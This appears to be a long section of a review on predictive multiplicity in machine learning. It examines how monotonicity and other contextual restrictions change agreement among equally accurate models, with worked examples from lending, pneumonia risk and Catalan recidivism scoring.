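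The income rule has two easily confused justifications, one factual and one normative. The factual justification is that extra money makes a loan easier to repay, so a model whose score falls as income rises has probably picked up noise or a flaw in the records. The normative justification is that a bank should not hold a higher income against anyone, whatever the records show. Good enough data on defaults could refute the factual justification but not the normative one.

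Wang and Gupta argue, mainly on normative grounds, that models should respect principles such as "do not penalize good attributes" and, when there are no other relevant differences, "favor the less fortunate". They suggest that worse speeding should never bring a smaller fine, that a juvenile should not receive a heavier penalty than an adult for the same crime, and that an emergency room might first treat whoever has waited longest if patients are otherwise alike. They call these principles deontological, meaning rules about how to treat a person rather than targets for overall results.

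One toy example involves both grounds for a restriction. A model predicts how highly an employer will rate a résumé from the candidate's years of experience. Its curve dips among people with little experience because the model has overfitted, and again among those with a lot because the employers in the training data discriminated by age. A monotonicity constraint removes both dips. At the low end, it corrects an error, since the employers didn't actually rate those candidates lower. At the high end, the employers did give older candidates lower ratings, so the only ground for the constraint is that a model should not repeat that discrimination.

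The factual ground for a restriction can also fail when the data are clean. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a grade average of 2.7. If its students were good, people with a 2.7 might pass the bar exam more often than people with a 2.9, and a model without data on which university each person attended would be right to predict this. Someone could still object to a scholarship system that penalises a student for better grades, but not on the ground that its predictions are wrong.

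When a constraint makes a model less accurate, the right reaction also depends on which of the two grounds the constraint has. If it rests on a factual claim, a large loss is evidence against that claim, provided the records are sound and plentiful. If it rests on a normative rule, the loss may just be the predictive value of the reason that the rule forbids. Wang and Gupta point out that a constraint can lower test accuracy when the test data contain the same bias as the training data, because a model that reproduces the bias then scores higher. If a bank defends a normative rule as a fact about repayment, it may have to drop the rule when someone produces contrary default statistics.

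### Asthma, age and arrests

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

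The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and feared that they had learned others nobody had spotted. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, in which anyone can see the weight on asthma and change its sign. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with some pairwise terms to data on 14,199 of these patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and they suspect the explanation is similar.

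The asthma pattern is real, and a model that includes it will do better on test data from the same hospitals. But the records show who died after treatment, while the hospital wants to know who would be in danger without it. The rule that asthma may never lower predicted risk is based on a fact about risk without treatment, which the records don't contain. In the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) added that the model that includes the pattern would be a good one for a health insurer. An insurer can assume that patients will get the usual treatment. A contextual restriction therefore depends on how the model will be used, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every use of the same data set.

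The rule also allows more than one repair. Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, and these repairs could lead to different decisions about the same patient. Training a model under the constraint would probably set the effect of asthma to zero, the closest permitted value to the negative one that fits the records best. The model would then predict the same risk for asthmatics as for similar patients without asthma, although Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatics are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital.

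Deleting the asthma column before training could be worse, because a related feature such as wheezing may take over part of the pattern, making it harder to notice. Caruana advises keeping suspect features in the model, checking their effects, and editing the model afterwards.

The proper direction for age also depends on the setting. In the pneumonia model, risk was flat up to 50, rose steeply between 66 and 90, and appeared to drop after 100. Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably due to overfitting, because the data included very few patients over 95, but they also mention that people who live that long may be unusually resilient. In the 2022 talk, Caruana removed the drop by enforcing monotonicity. With an additive model, a developer can do this after training by averaging neighbouring points on the curve that are out of order.

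A lender has no such obvious direction to impose for age. Younger applicants may have unsteady incomes and older ones may be about to retire, so repayment could improve with age and then get worse. A monotonicity constraint in either direction would then be wrong for some ages. Normative arguments also support more than one rule. Someone who objects to penalising the old could demand that the score never fall with age, but this would still let the lender give younger applicants lower scores. Someone who thinks age should not matter at all would want to exclude it, but would then have to decide what to do about length of credit history, which is bound to be short for a 20-year-old.

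The difficulty with arrests is measurement. Suppose two people each commit four offences, and the police detect a quarter of offences in one person's district and half in the other's. One person has one arrest and the other has two. A rule that more past arrests may never lower the predicted risk is reasonable for predicting future arrests in these districts. It fails as a claim about offending, because both people committed the same number of offences. Including the district as a feature would help, since the rule would then compare only people from the same district, but a court may not want someone's address to raise their predicted risk.

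Arrests are often the label as well as a feature, as in most of the data sets that Marx and colleagues used. Restricting the features does not correct bias in the label. If the police arrest some people more readily than others for the same conduct, every model in the restricted class still predicts arrests, and the models may agree about a person because they all reflect that bias. A normative rule might also exclude arrests without a conviction, which the monotonicity rule keeps as a feature, on the grounds that such an arrest is no reason to detain anyone.

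### Why accuracy cannot supply the restriction

Because of underspecification, a developer can't use accuracy to choose among these rules. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, a comment on Breiman's paper, compares this situation to a failure of *identification*. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. Causal effects often aren't identified, because several causal models can imply exactly the same observations. D'Amour calls the analogy inexact. One difference is that more data would reduce some of the disagreement between models in a Rashomon set.

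The evidence comes from a study of underspecification that D'Amour and 39 colleagues published in 2020. They examined neural networks for recognising images, reading medical scans, processing language and predicting clinical risk. For each task, they trained several versions of a network that usually differed only in their random starting weights, and checked that the versions performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. They then ran *stress tests* on properties the ordinary test didn't measure, such as accuracy on pixelated images or whether a prediction changed with the gender of a pronoun. Their results varied far more on the stress tests than on the ordinary one, sometimes by a factor of about ten. The random seed affected how sensitive the medical imaging networks were to the type of camera, and how much the clinical risk models depended on physicians' behaviour.

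Breiman suggested averaging the models in a Rashomon set. D'Amour accepts that this makes predictions more stable and often more accurate, but doubts that it solves the underlying problem. Averaging contradictory causal models that fit the data equally well rarely gives the right causal answer. In the 2020 study, averaging sometimes improved results on stress tests, but when the individual networks varied a lot, the average could do worse than the best of them. Averaging also doesn't help in the pneumonia case if every model trained on the hospital records rates asthmatics as low-risk, because the average will do so too.

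D'Amour concludes that developers have to engage more deeply with how they set up the problem, including by stating requirements more precisely, collecting better data, and using subject knowledge to add "well-motivated constraints" or variables. This supports contextual restrictions as one remedy among several. But the study, as D'Amour describes it, measured how much equally accurate models differ and did not show that adding constraints makes them agree.

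Sokol and colleagues also cite the philosopher James McAllister to support the idea that narrowing down a set of models may require outside information. In *Model Selection and the Multiplicity of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2007), McAllister criticises statistical techniques that pick out one model of a data set as the closest to the truth. Many data sets contain several patterns, each evidence of a different phenomenon. One of McAllister's examples is a series of temperatures recorded at one place, which contains daily and yearly cycles, slower cycles due to sunspots and the Earth's precession, and a long-term warming trend. McAllister holds that a model of any one of these patterns is very close to the truth.

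This claim differs from D'Amour's and supports the proposal less than the citation suggests. The temperature patterns are compatible. Petersen replies in *Multiple Patterns, Multiple Explanations* that they are all parts of one whole truth, and that the best description of the data would include them all. Nobody can combine two credit models this way when one approves an applicant and the other refuses her.

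McAllister's later paper, *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), is more useful for thinking about the asthma rule. It argues that no criterion can separate real patterns in data from spurious ones, so there is equal reason to think each reflects something in the world. That may be too generous to overfitted curves, but it fits the asthma pattern, which was real evidence of good treatment. The hospital should still reject the pattern because it answers the wrong question. McAllister does not allow people's interests to decide which patterns are real, but does allow them to guide the choice of which pattern to work with, and a contextual restriction only needs interests to guide that choice.

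### When the outside knowledge is in doubt

Data that cannot distinguish between models may also be unable to confirm the causal story behind a restriction. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that many incompatible mechanisms can produce the same observations, and that more observations of the same kind need not settle which is right. The paper's historical example is the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul-smelling places did have more disease, and cleaning them up often improved people's health, so the evidence available at the time fitted this theory as well as it fitted germ theory. A nineteenth-century developer could have required that a worse smell never lower the predicted risk of illness. This rule would have passed the test for a contextual restriction, and most experts would have approved of it. It might have worked where smells and germs occurred together, and then failed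 where contaminated water smelled clean.

McCormick treats the sign of a variable's effect as part of the mechanism, so a monotonicity constraint justified on factual grounds is a claim that needs support. McCormick asks researchers making such claims to do at least one of three things: state their assumptions and what remains unsettled, run tests that could distinguish between rival mechanisms, or describe the rivals they cannot rule out. The paper is about scientific discovery rather than lending, but a bank could reasonably do the same for each of its constraints.

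*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what can be learned from observations alone. Suppose that two causal models fit all the observations but give different answers about some share of possible interventions, in which someone deliberately changes one thing and sees what happens. A method that learns only from observations gets the same data whichever model is true, so for at least one of the two models, its expected error rate on those interventions is at least one half. Extra data don't help if they never include the situations that would separate the models.

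Khanzadeh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images of three handwritten digits in which the colour of the ink matched the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from those based on the digit's shape 26% of the time, as often as answers based purely on colour would. The researchers then chose edits on which the remaining explanations of a network disagreed, and discarded the explanations that the result contradicted. The surviving explanations agreed about all the permitted edits after an average of 13.6 edits per image. The guarantee holds only if the true explanation was among the initial candidates, and a developer who starts with the wrong causal explanations may never find out.

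Banks and hospitals can't experiment on people so freely. A bank can lend to some applicants it would normally refuse, but it can't change their upbringing. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical. In the pneumonia case, the decisive fact about how the records arose was that asthmatics went straight to intensive care. Anyone familiar with the hospitals' admission practices could confirm this without an experiment, so it is a firmer basis for a restriction than a general theory about who repays loans.

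Purely normative rules avoid much of this difficulty. People may disagree about whether a bank should ever penalise a higher income, but they can answer the question without knowing what causes default. Restrictions on causal paths are an exception, even when the motive is entirely normative. A bank may be certain that sex should affect a loan decision only through income and still not know which models break that rule, because that depends on what sex influences, and the data may fit several causal explanations.

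## When a smaller model class produces more agreement, and when it does not

A bank may be right to require that a higher income never lower a credit score, but the models that meet this requirement may still disagree on as many applicants as before. The effect of a restriction depends on which models it removes and on what the bank counts as "equally good" once those models are gone.

### Fixed and relative cutoffs

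Under a *fixed* cutoff, a model is good enough if it makes at most c errors on a given set of records. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, call the resulting set of models an *anchored* Rashomon set. Let H be the original model class and H′ the smaller one, so that every model in H′ also belongs to H. Restricting the class then never puts anyone new in dispute:

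1. A model in H′ with at most c errors is also a model in H with at most c errors, so every good model in H′ was already a good model in H.
2. If an applicant is in the disputable region of H′, two good models in H′ disagree about her.
3. Both of those models are good models in H too, so she was already in the disputable region of H.

The same reasoning covers Sokol and colleagues' definition, in which equivalent models all have exactly the accuracy a, provided that a stays the same.

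The proof compares whole classes. Listing every good model in a class is generally intractable, as Singh and Castillo point out, so experiments usually compare collections of trained models. If a bank trains 100 models without the income rule and 100 with it, neither collection is likely to contain the other, because training with the rule can produce models that ordinary training did not. The models trained with the rule could then disagree more than the others without contradicting the proof.

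Under a *relative* cutoff, a model is good enough if it makes at most ε more errors than the best model in the class. If H′ keeps one of the best models in H, the cutoff does not change and the proof still works. If the restriction removes them all, and the best remaining model makes Δ more errors than the old best, the cutoff rises by Δ and models that were previously too inaccurate now qualify.

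Ambiguity after the restriction still can't exceed that of the original class H at tolerance ε + Δ, because any model that qualifies in H′ with tolerance ε would also have qualified in H with tolerance ε + Δ. In experiments with neural networks, Apicella and colleagues found that ambiguity tended to level off once the tolerance was moderately large. Where that happens, widening the tolerance by a small Δ adds few disputed predictions.

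*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) allows the tolerance to be a percentage of the reference model's error. If the reference is the best model in the class, a restriction that makes the best model worse also widens the tolerance. If the bank instead chooses one reference in advance and keeps it after the restriction, a relative cutoff behaves like a fixed one. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* takes the reference from the class under study, so a bank whose restriction removed its reference would have to pick another.

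Searching more model classes can also leave fewer good models to choose from. Ewald and colleagues search several classes at once, such as linear models, trees and neural networks, and compare each model with the best one found in any of them. If one class is much more accurate than the others, whole classes can drop out of the set of good models.

The choice of cutoff can even reverse a finding. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2025) found less conflict where the two outcomes overlapped more, the opposite of what Watson-Daniels and colleagues found. It compared slightly different versions of the same data set under a fixed cutoff, so some models no longer met the cutoff on a version with harder cases. Earlier studies had let the cutoff vary with the task. The paper argues that what counts as a good model should depend on the task, not on how a developer processed the data.

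An applicant would have reason to complain if a bank lowered its standard of accuracy only because its own restriction on the model class had excluded the more accurate models. But if the bank keeps its standard, it may find that no model in the restricted class meets it.

### Three income groups

Suppose a lender has records of 300 past customers, 100 each with low, middle and high incomes, and knows only their income group and whether they repaid. A model approves or refuses each group as a whole, so the class contains eight models. A model makes one error for each member who defaulted in a group it approves and for each member who repaid in a group it refuses. The lender treats models as equally good if they make at most three more errors than the best model.

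It then adds the rule that a model that approves one group must also approve every higher-income group. This leaves four models: approve everyone, approve the middle and high groups, approve only the high group, or approve no one. The table shows the results for three sets of records, with each model labeled by the groups it approves.

| Case | Number who repaid (low, middle, high) | Good models without the rule | Good models with the rule | People in dispute |
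|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 49, 30, 80 | high (99 errors); low and high (101) | high (99) | 100 before, 0 after |
| (b) | 30, 49, 80 | high (99); middle and high (101) | high (99); middle and high (101) | 100 before, 100 after |
| (c) | 70, 30, 80 | low and high (80) | high (120); everyone (120) | 0 before, 200 after |

In case (a), refusing the low-income group is only slightly more accurate than approving it. The only rival to the best model approves people with low incomes while refusing those with middle incomes. The rule excludes this rival, which removes the disagreement without reducing accuracy. The rule works here even though the low-income group repaid more often than the middle-income group, contrary to what the rule assumes. Both groups repaid less than half the time, so the most accurate decision is to refuse both, which the rule allows.

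In case (b), the closely balanced group is the middle one. The two good models differ only in the income at which approval begins, and both satisfy the monotonicity constraint, which fixes the direction in which decisions can change as income rises but not the point at which they change. Here the constraint removes half the models in the class but neither of the good ones.

In case (c), the rule is badly wrong about the customers. The best model approves the low and high groups, and no other model comes within three errors of it. Once the rule excludes that model, the lender has to treat the low and middle groups alike or approve only the richer of the two, and the lowest possible number of errors rises from 80 to 120. Two models tie at 120. One refuses both the low and middle groups and the other approves both, so they disagree about 200 people, whereas there was no disagreement before the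 rule. A low-income applicant whom the lender refuses could point to the tied model that approves her, and also to the excluded model, which would have approved her and makes 40 fewer errors.

In this case, the limit on discrepancy from Marx and colleagues (twice the best model's error plus the tolerance) rises from 163 people to 243. This case is extreme, because its accuracy loss of about 13 percentage points is far larger than those in the benchmark of credit-risk models.

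A fixed cutoff changes the description of case (c) but doesn't solve the lender's problem. With a limit of 83 errors, no model that obeys the rule is good enough, so nobody is in dispute, but the lender has nothing to deploy. If the lender raises the limit to 123 errors for both classes, the unrestricted class has three good models, and they already disagree about the same 200 people. In that comparison, the disputes come from the lower accuracy standard, which the lender had to accept to keep the rule.

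Whether a restriction behaves like case (c) depends on how much it raises the lowest achievable error. Semenova and colleagues studied this for limits on complexity, using decision trees of different depths and polynomials of different degrees on 52 data sets. In all 52, enlarging a small class first reduced the error of its best model, but after a certain point the error hardly changed. A developer can therefore often shrink a very flexible class to about that point without moving a relative cutoff much. Shrinking it further raises the best error and the cutoff with it, so models that previously missed the cutoff can become rivals. The study did not test contextual rules this way, and a contextual rule can exclude the best model even from a very flexible class.

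### Two good models are enough for a dispute

A restriction settles an applicant's case only if it removes every good model that approves her or every good model that refuses her. Even removing most of the good models can leave her case unsettled. Suppose that 5% of a million good models would approve her and the rest would refuse her. If the bank kept only 100 of them, chosen at random, the chance that it had removed every model that approves her would be about 0.6%.

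Hsu and Calmon prove a related result for scores. Their measure, Rashomon capacity, describes how widely a person's scores vary across all the good models. For a yes-or-no outcome, it ranges from 1, when every model gives the same score, to 2, when one model gives "yes" a probability of 1 and another gives it 0. However large the Rashomon set is, it contains two models that together have the same capacity for that person as the whole set. The pair may differ from person to person, but a few models can still cover a whole data set. On the COMPAS data, 10 well-chosen neural networks showed most of the variation found among 163.

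The variety of the models can also matter more than their number. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial data in which no model could classify half of the people better than chance. The researchers trained 10,000 decision trees on one sample of the data, varying only the trees' settings and random seeds. These trees made similar predictions even where the outcomes were completely mixed, so they greatly understated the disagreement. Just 200 trees, each trained on a different random resample, came much closer to its true level. A bank that cut its class from 10,000 models to 200 might therefore see little change in disagreement, or even an increase if the 200 were trained on more varied data.

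### Which measures have to fall

If a restriction only removes models from the Rashomon set, some measures of multiplicity can't get worse. In their review, Ganesh and colleagues list ambiguity, discrepancy, Rashomon capacity and the range of scores a person can receive among these measures. Each is based on the most extreme disagreement in the set, which removing models can't increase. Hsu and Calmon require this property of any good measure of multiplicity. The guarantee holds only when the larger set contains the smaller one. Otherwise, the smaller set can have more disagreement, as when two models give a person scores of 0.85 and 0.10 while three others give 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60.

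Self-consistency doesn't have this property, because it depends on how the models split. In case (c) with a fixed limit of 123 errors, the three good models without the rule split two to one about both the low and the middle group, so everyone in those groups has a self-consistency of 1/3. The rule removes one model and leaves a one-to-one split, which lowers their self-consistency to zero. Ambiguity and discrepancy stay at 200 people. The average self-consistency of all 300 people falls from 0.56 to 0.33, the lowest possible value here, because it can't be less than one minus the discrepancy.

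A variant of ambiguity in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* has a similar problem. It counts a person only if more than some share δ of the models give that person the less common prediction. With δ at 0.4, it would count nobody in case (c) before the rule and 200 people after it. Self-consistency is still useful because, unlike ambiguity, it reflects how many models disagree about a person. But a bank that reports self-consistency can't assume that removing models will improve it.

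### How far apart two good models can be

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, measure disagreement by the distance between two models' scores. Their method gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how many good models a class contains. Let y be 1 if a customer repays and 0 otherwise, and let a model f give each customer x a score f(x), its estimate of the chance of repayment. The model's *mean squared error* is

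MSE(f) = average of (y − f(x))²,

and the disagreement between two models is

D(f₁, f₂) = average of (f₁(x) − f₂(x))².

Now imagine a third model, f̄, whose score for each person is halfway between those of f₁ and f₂. The *midpoint identity* is

D(f₁, f₂) = 2 × (MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 × MSE(f̄)).

For example, suppose that a customer who repaid has scores of 0.6 and 0.8. The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, and the squared error of the midpoint, 0.7, is 0.09. The right-hand side is 2 × (0.20 − 0.18) = 0.04, which is the square of the gap between the scores. To prove the identity in general, write r₁ and r₂ for the two models' errors on one person. Ordinary algebra gives

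(r₁ − r₂)² = 2r₁² + 2r₂² − (r₁ + r₂)².

The left-hand side is the squared gap between the two scores, because y cancels out. The last term is four times the squared error of the midpoint. Averaging over everyone gives the identity.

It follows that two models can disagree a lot only if their midpoint is clearly more accurate than they are on average. If the model class contains the midpoint, this limits how much its best models can disagree. A class is *closed under averaging* if it contains the midpoint of any two of its models. Let M be the lowest mean squared error in such a class, and suppose that f₁ and f₂ are each within ε of it. The midpoint belongs to the class, so its error is at least M. Therefore

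D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 2 × ((M + ε) + (M + ε) − 2M) = 4ε.

If one of the two is the best model, the same calculation gives 2ε. This works even when the models are inaccurate and M is large, as long as both models are close to M.

The limit on average distance also restricts how many people can have very different scores. Everyone whose two scores differ by at least t contributes at least t² to the average, so the share of such people is at most 4ε/t². With ε = 0.0001 and a gap of 0.1, that is 0.0004/0.01, or 4%. The guarantee weakens quickly as the tolerance grows, allowing 40% of people to have scores at least 0.1 apart at ε = 0.001, and everyone at ε = 0.0025.

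The 4% applies to one pair of models at a time, and another pair may disagree about a different 4%. Like the limit on discrepancy, the bound therefore does little to constrain ambiguity.

### Which restrictions keep this guarantee

Monotone functions are closed under averaging. If neither of two scores falls as income rises, their average doesn't fall either. Models that exclude a feature are also closed under averaging, since the average of two models that ignore marital status ignores it too. The same is true of additive models, provided that the contributions add up directly to the score. Logistic regression models are not closed under averaging, because the average of two logistic probability curves is usually not a logistic curve.

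Many limits on a model's size or format stop a class from being closed under averaging. Suppose a bank allows its models to use only one feature, and income and savings predict repayment equally well. The income model and the savings model tie for best, but they may disagree about many applicants. Their average would usually be more accurate than either, but the bank's limit excludes it because it uses two features. Requiring whole-number weights causes the same problem, since the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. Scoring systems with a few whole-number weights, which Semenova and colleagues use as an example of a simple class, have both limits. Trees of limited depth aren't closed under averaging either, because a single tree may need twice the depth to represent the average of two.

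This gives monotonicity and feature exclusion an advantage over many technical limits. But it doesn't show that restricting a class increases agreement, because the class of all possible scoring functions is also closed under averaging. A bank that adds an income rule to that class keeps the same 4ε guarantee. The rule can increase agreement only by removing particular competing models, as in case (a), or by making it easier to get close to the best model with limited data.

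Eaton and colleagues also have a bound for classes that aren't closed. Let R(d) be the lowest mean squared error of any tree of depth d. Two trees of depth d that are both within ε of it satisfy

D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 4 × (R(d) − R(2d) + ε).

If the best tree of depth 7 has an error of 0.180 and the best tree of depth 14 has an error of 0.175, the bound is 0.02 + 4ε. If doubling the depth does not reduce the error, the bound is 4ε again. A similar result holds for neural networks when the number of internal units doubles.

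Larger models can agree more because the gain from doubling their size eventually becomes small. The guarantee of agreement is weaker when a tree is cut down to a depth at which extra depth would still help a lot. The guarantee also assumes that training comes close to the best tree of its depth, which ordinary software that chooses one split at a time doesn't ensure. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since the error may have stopped falling because even models twice the size haven't found an important pattern.

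Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, observed this effect of size in networks that classify medical images. For each of five data sets, they trained 50 copies of a network with 5.3 million adjustable weights and 50 of a similar network with 19.5 million. Within each group, only the random starting weights of the last layer varied. On two data sets, the larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed was 9.9 and 12.8 points higher. On the other three, accuracy and the overall share of agreement hardly differed between the two sizes, although for 2% to 5% of the images, all copies agreed at one size but not at the other.

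Their explanation is that errors create the "space" for disagreement, so a more flexible model class reduces disagreement when it improves accuracy. This counts against a general rule that simpler models agree more. Cavus and colleagues' comparison of algorithms gave that rule only weak support.

### Close scores on opposite sides of a threshold

A bank that approves or refuses applicants must convert its scores into decisions, and the 4ε bound doesn't limit how many decisions change. Case (c) shows how bad this can be. Suppose the lender now gives each group a score between 0 and 1, and the score can't fall as income rises. The low, middle and high income groups have repayment rates of 70%, 30% and 80%. The best scores that obey the rule are 0.5 for both the low and middle groups, which is their combined repayment rate, and 0.8 for the high group. No other scores that obey the rule do as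 well, so the tie between the two yes-or-no models disappears.

But suppose two other models both give the high group 0.8, while one gives the low and middle groups 0.49 and the other gives them 0.51. Each has a mean squared error about 0.00007 above the best, within a tolerance of 0.0001, and no one's two scores differ by more than 0.02. If the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it will refuse 200 people under the first model whom it would approve under the second.

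This example puts two-thirds of the customers right at the threshold, which would be unusual in practice. To turn the bound into a guarantee about decisions, a bank would need to know how many applicants have scores close to its threshold. Suppose the deployed model puts 10% of applicants within 0.1 of the threshold. A rival model can reverse the decision for any of them with a small change in score. Reversing the decision for anyone else requires a change of at least 0.1, which the bound allows for at most 4% of applicants. The rival model could therefore reverse at most 14% of decisions.

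The rule can also push people's scores towards the threshold. Without it, the best scores in case (c) would be 0.7 and 0.3, both well away from 0.5. A false rule makes the lender combine two different groups, and here their average falls at the threshold, where a small change in score can change the decision.

### Restrictions when data are scarce

Everything so far has treated the records as fixed. A correct restriction can also reduce the disagreement between models trained on different samples of customers. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, divides the error that a trained model makes on new cases into two parts:

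- *Approximation error* is the error of the best model in the class.
- *Estimation error* is the additional error of the trained model, which arises because the data were too limited to identify the best one.

Restricting a class tends to lower the second part and may raise the first. With high probability, the estimation error of the model that fits the training data best is at most a constant times

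√((v − log δ) / m).

Here m is the number of records, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and v is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. The lender's eight yes-or-no models can give the three income groups any combination of decisions, so v is 3. Under the income rule, no model can approve a group while refusing a richer one, so v is 1. With δ at 0.05, reducing v from 3 to 1 lowers the bound by about 18%, as much as having 50% more records would.

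With more features, monotonicity alone may not be enough. Suppose neither a higher income nor a longer credit history may count against an applicant. The rule sets no order between someone with a higher income and a shorter history and someone with a lower income and a longer history. Given any number of applicants, each with more income and less history than the one before, models that satisfy the rule could label them in every possible way, so the VC dimension is infinite and the bound is useless. A bank would also need another limit, such as requiring a linear model or a shallow tree.

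The income rule can stabilise decisions when the sample for one group is small. Suppose the lender has records of only five low-income customers, along with 100 middle-income customers, of whom 30 repaid, and 100 high-income customers, of whom 80 repaid. Without the rule, the most accurate model approves the low-income group if three of the five repaid and refuses it if only two did, so one customer's repayment can change the decision for the whole group. Under the rule, approving the low-income group would also mean approving the middle-income group, which would add 40 errors. The lender therefore refuses both groups, even if all five low-income customers repaid. Two lenders with different small samples of low-income customers would reach the same decision, which would be right if low-income customers really repay no more often than middle-income ones.

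For scores, low estimation error leads to agreement through the midpoint identity. If two samples each produce a model within ε of the best in a class closed under averaging, the two models differ by at most 4ε. Sterkenburg's bound is for yes-or-no errors, so a bank can't use it directly as ε. Eaton and colleagues cite a more direct result by Kur and colleagues for squared error. It assumes that the class contains the true relationship between features and outcomes, that the noise is independent and averages zero, and that the class is convex, meaning closed under any weighted average. The best-fitting model then varies between samples by no more than the *minimax rate*, the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee. Removing relationships known to be false can't raise this rate, because it only removes possible worst cases.

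All of this depends on whether the smaller class still contains a good model. According to Sterkenburg, the theory of estimation error can't answer that, so it takes knowledge of the subject. Semenova and colleagues prove that, for finite classes, if the smaller class contains a model whose true error is within γ of the larger class's best, then the smaller class's lowest training error will probably exceed that best true error by at most γ plus a term that shrinks with more data. With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, that term is about 1.2 percentage points. The bank can't check the condition directly, because it concerns errors on people the bank has never seen. But if adding a rule raises the training error by much more than this, as in case (c), the bank should suspect that the rule excludes the good models, unless the unrestricted model had overfitted.

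With very little data, the bank may get no such warning. Suppose the rule is false because 70% of low-income customers repay. With only five of them on record, the bank refuses the whole group and sees almost no loss of accuracy. As it collects more low-income records, refusing the group reduces accuracy more, until approving both the low and middle groups becomes the better choice. The two choices tie at 100 low-income records, as in case (c). More data would never lead the bank to the most accurate decision, which is to approve the low-income group and refuse the middle one. Two banks applying the same false rule could therefore treat the same low-income applicant differently just because one had served more low-income customers.

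## Evidence on whether restricted models agree about individuals

How much a restriction reduces disagreement between models depends on the data and the model class, so it has to be measured. The most relevant measurement comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk-assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Singh and Castillo built new scoring models for the same task under monotonicity constraints and counted how often the models agreed about a prisoner.

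### Scoring prisoners in Catalonia

RisCanvi estimates the chance that a prisoner will reoffend and sorts prisoners into low, medium and high risk. Prison staff consider the result when they advise on parole and sentence conditions, and they can overrule it. The tool uses 20 static features, such as the age when a person began offending, and 23 dynamic features, which can change during a sentence, such as level of education, drug dependence and conflicts with other inmates.

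A person counts as a reoffender if they commit a crime within five years of release and return to prison for it. Applying the legal definition by hand is slow, so Singh and Castillo wrote a program to do it and corrected it until its labels matched those of researchers at the Catalan justice department. This produced a data set of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data. They trained on 10,135 of these and tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019. They left out the unconfirmed non-reoffenders released from 2015 to 2018.

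Each new model is a points system. It multiplies every feature by a whole-number weight, adds up the results, and predicts reoffending if the total reaches a threshold. Singh and Castillo coded the features so that a higher value always means more risk, and allowed only weights from 0 to 100. Overcoming a drug dependence therefore can't raise a prisoner's score if the other features stay the same. This is a contextual restriction, because it rests on what prison staff expect and on the purpose of rehabilitation. The paper describes progress as lowering the score by design, which is slightly too strong, because progress on a feature with zero weight leaves the score unchanged.

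Singh and Castillo searched for models in two stages. They first ran an optimisation program ten times, for four hours each and with different random seeds, to look for the points system with the lowest balanced error, which is the average of the error rates for reoffenders and non-reoffenders. Starting from each result, they then looked for models whose balanced error was at most a set tolerance higher and whose error rates differed as little as possible between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They kept the models with the smallest differences. At a tolerance of one percentage point, the ten runs produced 78 models in total.

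### How often the 78 models agreed

The average self-consistency on the test set was 91%. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people, so the ambiguity was about 30%, or roughly 560 people.

These figures imply that the disputed prisoners had an average self-consistency of about 0.7. A split of 64 models to 14 gives that value, so a clear majority of models agreed about the average disputed prisoner. Most disputes concerned prisoners whose scores were close to the threshold.

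The 78 points systems showed high agreement even though their weights varied widely for both static and dynamic features. Agreement also remained high within demographic groups, in random subsets of 5 to 25 models, and at tolerances of up to five points.

High agreement did not mean high accuracy. Points systems from the first stage of the search misclassified 35.4% of the test set on average. If the 78 models had a similar error rate, two drawn at random would disagree on about 9% of people and both be wrong on about 31%.

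### The lowest agreement possible at a given accuracy

Singh and Castillo also prove a lower bound on average self-consistency. Suppose that K models have an average error of L. The average number of models that are wrong about a person is then μ = K × L. If δ is the fractional part of μ, the bound is

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2].

The bound comes from counting the pairs of models that disagree. If r of the K models are wrong about someone, the other K − r are right, and with yes-or-no predictions every wrong model disagrees with every right one. So r(K − r) of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs disagree. For a fixed total number of errors, disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the people, and the bound is the self-consistency in that worst case.

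The three loan models from the opening example each have an error of 20%. With K = 3, both μ and δ are 0.6, and the bound is

1 − [0.6 × 2.4 − 0.6 × 0.4] / 3 = 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.6.

If the six mistakes had been about six different people, each of those people would have had a self-consistency of 1/3, and the average would have been 0.6. The actual average was about 0.67 because models A and B made the same mistake about person 7.

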